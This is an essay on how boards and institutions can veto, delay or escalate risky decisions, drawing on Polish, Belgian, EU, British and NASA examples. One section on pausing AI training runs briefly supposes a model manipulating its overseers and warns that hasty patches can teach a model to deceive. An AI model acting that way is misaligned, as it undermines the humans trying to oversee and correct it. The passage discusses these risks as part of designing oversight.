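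Poland's liberum veto is a well-known example of a veto causing paralysis. From the mid-seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Between 1736 and 1763, no ordinary session passed any laws. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, shortly before Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing up the country. Historians have traditionally blamed the veto for leaving the state too weak to defend itself. Others see it more as a symptom of that weakness, because powerful nobles and foreign governments bribed deputies to use it and might have found another way to wreck the sessions.

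### Vetoes over a short list of matters

Governments and investors often hold vetoes that cover only certain decisions. When governments privatised companies in the 1980s and 1990s, many kept a golden share, which let them block decisions such as a foreign takeover. The European Court of Justice ruled on several of these in June 2002. It struck down France's powers over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because the government could refuse large shareholdings without precise criteria. It upheld Belgium's powers over two gas companies. Belgium could oppose only certain decisions about strategic assets, such as pipelines. It had to act within a fixed time, give reasons, and defend them in court if challenged. The court was protecting investors' freedom to move capital, so its rulings don't establish which veto worked better, but Belgium's conditions would suit a safety veto well.

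The US government acquired a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. Three months later, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after the Commerce Secretary threatened to use the share's veto. The veto worked as its designers intended, and the rest of the business carried on, but the company had to keep running a mill it had wanted to idle.

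Investors in private companies can usually veto a few decisions, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank above theirs. A veto over one essential matter can be enough to control a company. Georgetown, an investor in the database company Basho Technologies, used its veto to block new funding until Basho was nearly out of money and had to accept financing from Georgetown on harsh terms. In 2018 the Delaware Court of Chancery held Georgetown liable and awarded about $20 million.

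### What happens when a company is deadlocked

Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian if a board is too divided to reach the required vote, the stockholders can't end the division, and the business faces irreparable injury. It can also appoint one when stockholders are too divided to elect new directors. In 2015 it ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two founders, who each controlled about half the votes, could no longer work together. One of the founders eventually bought it. Many joint ventures try to avoid court with a clause that lets one owner name a price at which the other must buy or sell.

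These remedies settle who will own or run the company, not whether a particular product is safe. A court probably would not appoint a custodian over one blocked release, since the rest of the business can continue. Some companies give the chair a casting vote, but it only breaks ties, so it would not help when a release needs five votes and gets four in favor and three against. Referring the question to an independent expert suits a safety dispute better, provided the directors agree beforehand to accept the answer.

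### Making a block harder to abuse

Requiring co-signatures removes many false alarms, as the earlier calculation showed. But allies can easily co-sign for each other, as the unionist parties did. Tonge told MPs that signatures should have to come from more than one community. On a board, the second signature could come from a director appointed by a different shareholder, or from someone who had examined the evidence separately. A lone specialist who is right, though, may find nobody to co-sign.

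Written reasons are easy to require, but they achieve little unless someone checks them. In 2020 the Northern Irish parties agreed that every petition would state its grounds. In May 2026 the committee drafting the Assembly's rules decided to make the statement voluntary, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Committee on Procedures* (2026). By contrast, members who want to use the Stormont Brake, a separate procedure for objecting to certain EU laws, must satisfy a legal test. 4ni's *Alliance Criticises Failed DUP Stormont Brake Bid* (2026) reported that the UK government rejected a DUP request in November because it did not meet this test.

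Bosnia has a stricter check. A majority of the Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates in one chamber can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people. If another group's delegates challenge this, a commission of three has five days to settle the matter before it goes to the Constitutional Court. Schwartz reports that delegates use this veto very rarely, and thinks court review may be part of the reason. They may also not need it, because another veto lets enough representatives of either half of the country block a law without showing any harm.

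Schwartz now proposes that Northern Ireland presume a petition about flags, language or national identity is legitimate unless its opponents show that the measure would do no appreciable harm to another community. A board could similarly presume that a block is legitimate if the members behind it describe a specific catastrophic danger, and let an outside reviewer lift the block if the evidence shows no appreciable risk. The reviewer would need a deadline, since Schwartz warns that people might start a review just to cause delay.

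A veto limited to listed subjects can still cause trouble, as Cyprus's tax veto did. The list can also omit the danger that matters. Schwartz makes this point about Northern Ireland, where almost any issue can suddenly become a dispute between the communities. A board could instead list what the veto can never cover, such as pay, appointments and budgets, without specifying which kinds of danger it can cover.

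A limit on the number of uses makes a veto holder choose carefully. Hansard records Tonge's suggestion that each party should have only one or two petitions in the life of an Assembly. But a director who mistakenly vetoes 20 percent of safe products would use up two vetoes in about ten releases and have none left if the eleventh were dangerous. The majority could also bring forward a minor product to draw out the last veto. Restoring a veto whenever tests confirm the danger would partly solve this. The limit should apply to each release, so that a company can't split a product into several votes to exhaust the veto, and an objector can't block the same product repeatedly on the same evidence.

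An override lets a larger vote defeat a veto, but the board needs to check how many votes it requires. If two directors on a seven-member board can veto a release and five can override them, the veto only forces a second vote, which the two will lose unless someone changes sides. If an override takes six votes, the same two can block the release indefinitely. The number of votes needed for an override becomes the number needed for any release that two directors oppose.

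This is still better than requiring six votes for everything, because uncontested releases can pass by an ordinary majority. But if the override fails, the block lasts until someone changes their mind, unless the rule includes a time limit, as in the Belgian parliament's procedure, which only delays a bill.

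## Granting a delay that ends on its own

When two directors veto a release, they decide both whether the board should look at the product again and whether the company should hold it back for good. Looking again requires much less evidence. In the earlier example, a delay was worthwhile once the chance of disaster passed one in 4,000, but cancelling was better than delaying only above about one in 21. A temporary hold lets a minority make the board look again, but leaves the final decision to the whole board.

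### Setting the terms

A mistaken hold does much less harm than a mistaken veto, so it should take fewer directors to start one. In the earlier example, requiring three of the seven directors worked best and requiring two was nearly as good, although requiring two would delay 42 percent of safe products. A board could also let one director start a hold of a few days and require two or three for a longer one.

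The length of the delay should depend on the test that could settle the dispute. If that test takes six weeks, a 30-day hold will expire before the result arrives. The board also has to decide when the clock starts, because management could use up most of the time by handing over data slowly. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must usually wait 30 days. If regulators ask for more documents, a second wait usually ends 30 days after the companies supply them, so supplying them slowly doesn't reduce the time regulators have to review them. To stop the merger for longer, regulators normally have to go to court.

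If nobody tests anything during the hold, the company would have done better to decide on the first day. Whoever starts a hold should therefore state the question they want answered. Within a day or two, the board should name someone to answer it and give that person access to the product and the data.

Whether to renew a hold depends on how likely danger still is after the first round of tests. Suppose one release in 1,000 is dangerous and three directors have raised an alarm, which puts the chance of danger at about one in 1,200. The testers catch 80 percent of real dangers, so a clean result cuts the chance to about one in 5,900, and the board should release the product. If one release in 100 is dangerous, the same three alarms put the chance at about one in 120, and a clean month of testing cuts it to about one in 590. A second month of testing is then worthwhile, and a third is narrowly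 so.

Extending a delay by another month assumes that the new month's tests can catch dangers that the previous month's tests missed. The board usually learns very little from running the same test again. It should therefore renew a delay only if there is new evidence, a different test to run, or a test that is nearly finished, and it should cap the number of renewals.

The last setting is what happens when the delay ends. If the release then goes ahead automatically, management gains by stalling. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts this risk for clinical trials, where a company may normally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. If the release is automatically blocked, the objectors gain by stalling. A new vote seems best for most boards because neither side wins simply by waiting, but it needs a fixed date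 and a quorum that the alarmed directors can't break by staying away.

### How legislatures use delays

Several legislatures let a minority or a second chamber delay a law but not defeat it. Their rules differ most in what happens when the delay ends.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Length | When time runs out | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament Acts | House of Lords | At least 13 months in practice | The Commons can pass the bill alone | Seven bills passed without the Lords; three more that the Lords accepted on their return |
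| Belgian alarm bell | Three quarters of a language group in the lower house | 30 days | The house votes | Two |
| EU emergency brake | One member state | Up to four months | The law fails, or at least nine states go ahead without the rest | Apparently none |
| Ioannina arrangement | EU states that fall somewhat short of a blocking minority | "A reasonable time" | The Council can vote | One or two failed attempts, by most accounts |

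#### The British Parliament Acts

Until 1911 the unelected House of Lords could veto almost any bill. After it blocked the government's budget in 1909, Parliament replaced the veto with a power to delay bills by about two years, which it cut to about one year in 1949.

Under the UK's *Parliament Act 1911*, as amended, a bill can become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passes it in two successive sessions and the Lords reject it each time. At least a year must pass between the Commons' first main debate on the bill and its final vote in the second session. The bill must be the same each time, apart from updates and changes the Lords made, although the Commons can suggest further amendments for the Lords to accept. Failing to pass a bill counts as rejecting it, so the Lords can't extend the delay by doing nothing.

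The Act leaves the Lords a full veto over any bill that would extend a Parliament beyond five years. The exception is sensible because a majority that could postpone elections might never have to face the voters. A board could similarly use holds for ordinary releases and keep a veto for the few it could never reverse.

According to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, the Commons has used this procedure to pass seven bills, including the 1949 amendment and the 2004 ban on hunting with dogs. Governments reintroduced three others with the procedure in mind, and the Lords accepted them the second time. UK Parliament lists these as a Scottish temperance bill in 1913 and two bills on trade unions and nationalisation in the 1970s. These totals understate the Acts' effect, because the Lords have little reason to defeat a government bill that can become law a year later without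 their consent.

The Lords formally lost all seven disputes. But a delay can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. The Commons first passed the third Irish Home Rule bill in January 1913, and it became law in September 1914, after the First World War had begun. Parliament suspended the Act the same day, and it never took effect.

A recent bill on assisted dying in England and Wales shows how hard it is to tell what a delay has achieved. The Commons approved the bill twice, by 55 votes and then by 23, but it ran out of time in the Lords in spring 2026. ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026) reported that supporters had suggested using the Parliament Acts if the Lords stalled it again. They could not do so because the Commons rejected a nearly identical bill in September by 286 votes to 270, according to Associated Press' *UK lawmakers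 vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026). One member who switched sides, Janet Daby, said she had never been entirely comfortable with her earlier position.

The extra time may have let some members reconsider. However, the majority had already shrunk by more than half before the bill reached the Lords, so it might have disappeared anyway. The Commons reconsidered the bill only because its supporters had to start again. If the first approval had stood until the delay ended, nobody would have discovered that the majority had gone. This is another argument for ending a hold with a new vote.

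#### The Belgian alarm bell

Belgium's lower house divides its members into Dutch-speaking and French-speaking groups. Under Article 54 of the constitution, three quarters of either group can sign a motion declaring, with reasons, that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities. The house must then suspend work on the bill. The cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers apart from the prime minister, has 30 days to give a reasoned opinion, and the house then votes on the opinion or the bill. A group can use this procedure only once per bill and cannot use it for budgets.

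A board would want terms close to these, with a high threshold, written reasons, a deadline, a named reviewer and no second attempt. Members have used the procedure only twice since its creation in 1970. French speakers used it in 1985 against a bill on higher education in the Flemish province of Limburg, and in April 2010 against a bill to split the electoral district around Brussels. By then the government had fallen over the district, and parliament dissolved for an election before the 30 days were up. In 2012 the parties split the district as part of a wider deal that included concessions to French speakers. The alarm bell gave the parties time to reach that deal, but the fall of the government probably mattered more.

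#### The emergency brake and Ioannina

The emergency brake in the EU treaties (European Union, 2016) lets one member state suspend a law on social security for migrant workers or on criminal justice. The state must declare that the law would affect important aspects of its social security system or fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system. National leaders, meeting as the European Council, then have four months to discuss the law.

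For social security, the law fails if the leaders do nothing. They normally act by consensus, and the objecting country's leader is one of them, so a determined state can turn the four-month delay into a veto. For criminal justice, if the disagreement lasts, the treaty lets any nine or more of the other states adopt the law among themselves. A company could similarly release a product only in a market or to a group of customers that the alarm doesn't concern, though this doesn't help if the product could harm people elsewhere.

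No state appears to have formally used the brake. Its main effect came earlier, when governments were deciding whether to give up their vetoes in these areas. EUR-Lex's *Flexibility in EU decision-making*, an official summary, credits the brake with persuading the most reluctant countries to accept majority voting. Directors who want a veto may likewise accept a hold instead if they trust it to work.

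The Ioannina arrangement, agreed in 1994, lets states that narrowly lack the votes to block a decision in the EU's Council of Ministers prolong discussion of it. Since April 2017, these states have needed at least 55 percent of either the population or the number of states required for a blocking minority (European Union, 2007). The Council must then keep discussing the matter and do all it can to find a satisfactory solution "within a reasonable time".

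Leaders disagreed about how long a reasonable time was. Poland's prime minister said in 2007 that it could be two years, and other leaders called this a misunderstanding. Taylor (2007), in *The reform treaty*, pointed out that other EU deadlines could limit the delay to about three months. A board can avoid this argument by specifying the length of the delay in days.

Sources disagree about whether and how often the arrangement has been used. European Voice (1995) reported that ministers had invoked it for the first time at an agriculture meeting that October. Taylor counted two failed attempts to use it, one by Spain and one by a British minister during the mad cow disease crisis, but also quoted a member of the European Parliament who said nobody had ever used it. DW's *The EU Treaty* (2007) found only one failed attempt, over Portuguese sardines. None of these sources credits the arrangement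 with changing a decision.

### Why workers rarely stop the job

In offshore drilling and some other dangerous industries, any worker can stop a job. The US rule for offshore oil and gas dates from 2013, three years after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers. It requires companies to let everyone on site stop work, without fear of reprisal, if the work creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental damage. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work can resume when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the site decides that the danger has passed, and that person must put the decision in writing.

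The power to stop work is therefore very broad, but only one person can restart it, and that person may also be responsible for keeping the job on schedule. The rule sets no minimum length for a stop and doesn't require the worker who called it to agree that the danger is over. This works for a loose cable that everyone can see being fixed, but much less well for a disputed risk, because the person in charge can simply disagree and end the stop after two minutes.

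The power to stop work is also narrower in American law generally. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, from which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. The Supreme Court upheld a regulation protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. But as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, such a right lets workers refuse their own tasks, not halt a whole project.

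People often don't use the formal authority they have. The companies running Deepwater Horizon had told workers that anyone could stop a job. On the day of the explosion, a pressure test gave readings that should have warned the crew that the well was not sealed, but they settled on a harmless explanation and carried on. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster cited a survey of the rig's crew from the month before, in which 46 percent of respondents thought some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

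Stopping can also be so expensive that people hesitate even in an obvious emergency. In 1988, a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A neighbouring platform connected to it by pipeline kept producing oil for about an hour after the first explosion.

Researchers have also found more ordinary reasons why workers may not stop a job. The title of a 2018 paper by David Weber and colleagues, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, refers to one of them, which is that workers who stop still have to finish the job. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, by Jop Havinga, Kym Bancroft and Andrew Rae (2021), questions whether workers think in terms of stopping at all. When something looks wrong, people often adjust how they are doing the job. That is usually sensible, but a series of small adjustments can leave a crew still working after it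 should have stopped.

A company with no recorded stops may therefore have safe work, or its workers may be too frightened to stop it, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Training may help. Hastings-Woodhouse points to airlines, which teach junior crew members to be assertive because communication failures, especially from junior to senior staff, have often caused accidents. Many directors would find it awkward to delay a launch that the chief executive has already announced, even though they have more status than a junior deckhand.

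### Letting any employee pause an AI training run

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government AI project, described earlier, is meant to make stopping easy. The first stop would be short, and each extension would need approval from someone more senior. One designated person would carry out any employee's instruction to halt a training run, so a junior employee wouldn't need permission from several managers. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt through the person on duty, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

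How much this would interrupt the work depends mostly on how long each halt lasts. Suppose the project has 500 technical staff and each of them halts a run by mistake once every five years. That is 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. If each one lasts an hour, the project loses about 1 percent of its training time, plus the time it takes to restart. If each one lasts a day, it loses 27 percent. A large organisation could therefore let everyone halt a run for an hour, but probably not for a day.

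The same arithmetic is a reason to require senior approval for any longer halt. If a tenth of the false alarms passed the first review and lasted a day, the project would lose another 3 percent of its time. A saboteur is harder to deal with, because one person could start a new halt whenever the last one ended. The project could reduce that risk by requiring a second person to support any repeat halt on the same grounds.

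The condition for resuming is a bigger problem. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case before training resumed, but also says that nobody may be able to produce a watertight one for very advanced models before developers can train them. If the requirement applied after every halt, one employee's suspicion could stop training indefinitely. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that long pauses will probably be necessary, which may be right for a project that could cause a catastrophe, but the board should decide on them deliberately. It would make more sense to require a safety case only if reviewers found the alarm credible, and otherwise to let training resume.

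A team that wants to restart quickly may train a model to stop showing a worrying behaviour without removing the cause. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can make the problem worse, for instance by teaching the model to deceive. The reviewers therefore need to check why the behaviour disappeared.

### How holds go wrong

The clearest sign of a failing hold is that nobody has started testing. After a week, the chair can ask what the testers have run, what they are waiting for and who is keeping them waiting. If the objectors haven't said what they want tested, the hold is probably serving some other purpose. If they have, and the testers are still waiting for access, management is stalling until the hold expires.

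A lot of activity can also hide a lack of progress. Macdonald (2026), in *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*, reported that a group of Lords proposed hundreds of amendments to the assisted dying bill before it ran out of time, and were accused of deliberately using up the time. That many amendments could be careful scrutiny of a bill about ending lives, as could a long list of questions about a product, so the board should ask which answers could change anyone's vote.

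A group can prolong a delay by taking turns requesting it, which is harder to spot than the same people repeatedly asking for more time. Before the Belgian alarm bell in 2010, opponents of splitting the Brussels district delayed the bill with another procedure, which lets a regional or community parliament suspend a federal bill for 60 days if it would harm that parliament's interests. Four assemblies used it one after another, starting in November 2007. If each of seven directors can start one 30-day hold, two of them can delay a product for 60 days and three for 90. The limit should therefore apply to each release and each stated danger, whoever raises it. A newly discovered danger should still allow a new hold.

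Sometimes the objection is unrelated to what is being delayed. In 2023 the US senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for months to protest against a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions. The officers had no control over the policy, and no review of their records could have ended the dispute. A rule that requires objectors to describe a specific danger in the product would prevent this kind of delay.

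Timing alone is weak evidence that directors requested a hold in bad faith. A hold that begins just as a rival launches a competing product will look suspicious, especially if a director has a stake in the rival. But directors are also more likely to raise honest alarms then, because that is when management is most likely to bring its own launch forward and cut testing short. Stronger evidence is that the objectors knew about the danger for months and said nothing, or that the test they want could have been run long ago. Directors with a financial interest in a competitor should have to declare it and find a co-signer who has none.

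Finally, harm can grow during a delay. If a month's delay costs $200 million instead of $20 million, perhaps because patients are going without a medicine, it is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is above one in 400. Three alarms would then no longer be enough to justify it. Delaying a security update could even increase the danger the delay is meant to reduce, because customers would keep using the faulty version.

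In April 2021 American health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six of nearly seven million recipients developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot. The agencies looked for more cases, found 15 in all, and lifted the pause after ten days with a new warning. The delay was acceptable partly because Americans could get two other vaccines. In a country with no alternative, a ten-day pause might have caused more deaths than the clots. A board should therefore estimate the harm from waiting when a hold begins, and update the estimate before each renewal.

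## Sending the disagreement to a higher authority

When a hold ends, the same seven directors vote again, and they may still be split five to two. Escalation moves the decision to a higher authority. NASA has an unusually well-documented procedure for this, called Formal Dissent. The agency's disputes over a shuttle launch in 2006 and a flight around the Moon in 2026 both ended with the top official accepting a risk that respected specialists had objected to.

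### How NASA's Formal Dissent works

The procedure grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and knocked a hole in the left wing. Managers declined to have the wing photographed in orbit, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a set of training slides, lists that refusal and the Challenger launch as cases in which dissenting views did not reach the right decision makers.

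The board that investigated Columbia recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, 2023). NASA now has Technical Authorities for engineering, safety, and health. These officials sit on a programme's review boards but do not answer to its managers. Their funding and performance reviews come from outside the programme. NASA requires the responsible Technical Authorities to agree formally to any decision that leaves some risk to safety. If the risk is to people, those who will take it must also consent.

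Any team member can raise a Formal Dissent, which works as follows:

1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to go through the process. In its governance handbook, NASA (2020) requires a substantive disagreement with a clear rationale, and excludes "vague or unyielding opposition". The 2007 slides also exclude "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it".
2. The two sides write a joint document. It sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends.
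3. They present it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. If the dispute is between a project manager and a Technical Authority, it goes up both chains of command together. In an emergency, they can present it orally and write it up later.
4. Managers at that level decide, record the decision and give it to the dissenter. If they overrule the dissent, they must explain why.
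5. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal, level by level, to the Administrator, who runs NASA.

The joint document is probably the most useful part for a company to copy. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* reports that in other programmes, writing a dispute down made it less personal and often settled it before it went any higher. But the dissenter needs the other side's cooperation to write it, and these rules set no deadline for finishing it. A board could let each side submit its own version if they haven't agreed on a joint one within two days.

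In a memo to its centres, NASA (2020) renamed the "Dissenting Opinion" the "Formal Dissent" because the old name implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. It also let the director of a centre send an urgent dissent straight to a senior official at headquarters, and required each centre to keep a list of its dissents and their status. NASA's leaders rejected a proposal to let the centres settle dissents themselves because it would have cut off the route to the Administrator. Requiring data keeps out idle complaints, but it could also keep out someone like Boisjoly, who had asked for data and not received it.

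Raising a dissent doesn't stop work. After telling the next level up, a manager may "proceed at risk" while the appeal continues if they think that is best for the project. According to the 2007 slides, NASA's safety chief has a separate power to suspend any activity in an extreme case. Proceeding at risk makes sense when engineers disagree about a part they can replace later, but not when the next step is a launch. A board that uses escalation should therefore hold the release until the appeal is answered, but let preparations continue.

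Hyde and colleagues describe a problem they call churn, in which people keep arguing about a risk that a programme has already accepted, but nobody files a formal dissent to force a final answer.

### The two "no go" votes on STS-121

After losing Columbia to a piece of foam that broke off the fuel tank, NASA removed that piece from the tank's design. But on the next flight, in July 2005, a one-pound chunk of foam came off another part of the tank. NASA removed the foam there too, leaving 37 smaller pieces called ice-frost ramps, which kept ice from forming on the brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. A new ramp design failed in wind tunnel tests, so managers decided to fly the next few missions with the old one. The first was STS-121, which the shuttle Discovery was due to fly on 1 July 2006.

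The largest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed roughly a tenth of a pound, compared with 1.67 pounds for the piece that hit Columbia. According to computer models, pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, and one could cause catastrophic damage if it hit the wrong place at the wrong moment. NASA's engineers rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning they would expect a disaster at some point in about 100 flights. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in that category.

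At the flight readiness review, which ended on 17 June, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted "no go". O'Connor feared that foam would damage the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles too badly for the astronauts to repair them well enough to fly home. He thought the risk was "just barely" unacceptable. Scolese thought NASA should fix the ramps before flying.

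Both men were worried about losing the shuttle, not the crew. Even a badly damaged Discovery could reach the International Space Station, where the astronauts could try to repair it or wait for rescue. The station could support nine people for quite a while, and NASA was preparing another shuttle, Atlantis, to fetch them.

This is why neither man appealed. On the certificate approving the flight, each crossed out "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote by hand that he was still "no go" but would not appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. O'Connor also pointed out that the appeal had in effect already happened, because the Administrator, Michael Griffin, had attended the review and formally accepted the risk there. O'Connor had voted no partly to make sure the decision reached Griffin.

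Griffin did not think the ramps belonged in the unacceptable category. He said he was accepting a risk to the programme but not to the crew, and that he would not want the programme to continue after another major incident. He also had a deadline, because NASA needed the shuttles to finish building the station before they retired in 2010. Many of the managers who agreed with him wanted to test one major change to the tank in flight before making another.

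The rescue plan was weaker than it sounded, because NASA would have had no time to change the ramps on Atlantis's tank. If foam had crippled Discovery, a second crew would have had to launch with the same fault. O'Connor agreed that this would be a tough call. Griffin's claim that he wasn't risking the crew depended on that launch, or on Russian capsules bringing some of the astronauts home.

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. Charles Camarda, an astronaut who had flown on the previous mission, considers it a near miss. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he writes that foam from the ice-frost ramps came off and just missed the left wing, and that NASA had estimated the risk from the ramps at about 1 in 100. At that rate, the chance of a disaster over the roughly 17 remaining flights would have been about 16 percent. A few flights with the old ramps were therefore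 much easier to justify than keeping them until 2010.

The escalation over STS-121 went fairly well. The objectors said exactly which loss they feared, and the person with the authority to accept the risk did so openly and gave reasons.

Objections from engineering and safety delayed a shuttle launch in February 2009. A hydrogen valve had broken on the previous flight, and nobody knew whether a loose fragment could puncture a pipe. Kohut and Cohen's *Getting to “Yes”* describes a review that lasted nearly fourteen hours. During it, an engineer learned by phone that one set of tests had used a material that was too soft. The chair described what a delay would do to the schedule, which some people took as pressure to approve the flight. He then gave each group forty minutes to confer before polling them, and engineering and safety said they weren't ready.

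Over the next two weeks, engineers worked out how to find small cracks in the valves without ruining them. Everyone was comfortable by the next review, so nobody had to appeal to the Administrator. Discovery flew on 15 March, 24 days after the original date. The delay was easier to accept than one in 2006 would have been, because a few weeks of tests could settle the question, while the ice-frost ramps needed a redesign that nobody had yet made work.

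### The Artemis II heat shield

In late 2022 NASA's Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight around the Moon. Its heat shield was made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away evenly. But chunks had broken off in more than 100 places, leaving some holes over an inch deep. In December 2024 NASA announced that the Avcoat had not been porous enough, so gas had built up inside and cracked it (National Geographic, *Artemis II's last test*).

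Artemis II would carry four astronauts, and workers had already attached its heat shield. About 6 percent of the Artemis I shield had been permeable, and that part had not cracked. The Artemis II shield had no permeable areas. NASA decided to fly it anyway and change the capsule's path home. Artemis I had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then come down again. Artemis II would descend more steeply and spend less time in the conditions that had caused the damage.

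NASA had several arguments for this. Its engineers had reproduced the damage in the laboratory, and data from Artemis I showed that a crew would have been safe. A new shield would have brought its own uncertainties, because NASA would have had to change how it made the blocks. The composite structure under the Avcoat had also briefly survived re-entry temperatures in tests, although nobody had designed it as a backup.

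Camarda, who had left NASA in 2019, was the most prominent critic. He argued that NASA's software could estimate when a crack would start but not how it would grow, and that chunks came off because cracks grew. Engineers had calibrated the software on flat samples four to six inches across, but the shield was a curved dish 16.5 feet wide. He also cited a NASA chart showing that 40 to 45 percent of the larger chunks had come off during the first dip into the atmosphere, which he thought meant that changing the path would do little to help. Dan Rasky, a heat shield specialist who had recently retired from NASA, also opposed flying with a crew and compared the situation to standing at the edge of a cliff in fog.

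Camarda wanted NASA to use a fuller physical model, but he said a retired researcher had built one and even that model could not predict when chunks would break off the shield. Nobody could calculate the risk very precisely, so the two sides mostly disagreed about whether NASA understood the shield well enough to fly people behind it.

Some members of the independent team that NASA appointed to review its investigation began with doubts. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that one of them, the former astronaut Danny Olivas, had serious reservations until January 2026. Camarda writes that an unnamed member said early on that he would not fly on Artemis II but later changed his mind. This may have been Olivas. Camarda also claims that the team's leader insisted on total agreement and allowed no dissent in the report. If so, this was a serious mistake, because an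 official who receives a unanimous report can't tell whether everyone was convinced or some members gave in.

Jared Isaacman, who had become Administrator the month before, held a three-hour meeting on 8 January to hear dissenting opinions. Olivas left it convinced. NASA's engineers had compared their software's predictions with laboratory tests, and the software had correctly reproduced the conditions that cracked the first shield. Camarda, by contrast, says that he had only one day to read the technical documents, that Isaacman began the meeting by declaring the decision final, and that he was not allowed to present his case. Isaacman said afterwards that the meeting had "only reaffirmed" his confidence.

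Both accounts could be accurate, since one person's doubts could have been resolved at the meeting while another's weren't addressed. But if Isaacman had already decided, the meeting served to explain his decision, not to hear an appeal. Camarda was also an outsider by then, and NASA wrote its Formal Dissent process for people on its own teams. Camarda says NASA engineers had filed a dissent years earlier, when the programme gave up the honeycomb structure that had held the Avcoat in older shields, and that programme leaders dismissed it. NASA says the honeycomb version had problems too, including cracked seams and weak material.

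NASA's mission managers voted unanimously to launch Artemis II, which took off on 1 April and splashed down safely on 10 April. NASA counted nine places on the heat shield where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). After further analysis, NASA (2026) concluded in October that the shield had performed as expected.

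The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA, also reviewed the results. One member, Paul Hill, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying", according to an Ars Technica article republished in *Raumfahrt* (2026). Hill had led the independent review team before the flight, so he was partly judging his own advice. He also said the new path cut the distance Orion could travel after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which makes it harder to avoid bad weather at the landing site. Later missions will use more permeable Avcoat.

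### What a safe flight proves

Before the landing, Camarda said the astronauts would probably get home. He was more afraid that a safe flight would persuade NASA's leaders that they made decisions well. Olivas disagreed with him about whether to fly but shared this worry, and said people who get lucky sometimes convince themselves they are better than they are.

A safe return proves very little by itself. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 20, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and an outsider thinks each group is equally likely to be right. If the crew returns safely, the outsider's confidence in the pessimists should fall only from 50 percent to 49 percent. If the crew is lost, it should rise to 98 percent. It would take 46 safe flights in a row to make the optimists ten times as likely to be right as the pessimists.

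The shuttle's history shows how misleading a run of successes can be. In the early 1980s NASA put the chance of a deadly failure at roughly 1 in 100,000 per flight, according to Camarda. Two crews eventually died in 135 shuttle flights, a rate of about 1 in 67. At that rate, a run of 24 safe flights, like the one before Challenger, would happen about 70 percent of the time.

The condition of the Artemis II shield is much better evidence than the crew's survival. If about 40 percent of the damage came from the first dip, and the new path did nothing to reduce that damage, the shield should have lost material in roughly 40 places. It lost material in nine, even though it was less permeable than the Artemis I shield. This counts strongly against Camarda's claim that the new path would do little, and supports NASA's explanation of the damage.

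The flight doesn't answer his other criticisms. The software still couldn't predict how cracks grow, and the shield's success doesn't show that the January meeting was fair. The decision to fly looks defensible mainly because most of the specialists who had studied the data closely supported it before the launch. But Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation and thought the crew would be safe, called the risk moderate, not low.

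A board can learn more from a release if both sides first write down predictions that can be tested without a disaster. The five satisfied directors might predict fewer than ten valve faults in the first thousand homes, and the two alarmed ones more than fifty. The board would then have a useful result within months, even if nobody was hurt. It should record near misses for the same reason.

### When the highest authority wants to launch

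Appealing to the person at the top helps only if that person is in a position to say no. Griffin had to finish the space station by 2010, and Isaacman was trying to speed up NASA's return to the Moon. The Technical Authorities are independent of each programme, but they get their power from the Administrator, who has to worry about every programme's schedule.

NASA's leaders can also change the arrangement. They reviewed the Technical Authorities' independent funding in 2018 and decided to keep it, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). In July 2025, the magazine *Flying* reported that more than 280 current and former employees had signed a letter of dissent against "rapid and wasteful changes" at the agency. The letter opposed changing the Technical Authority system for any reason other than safety.

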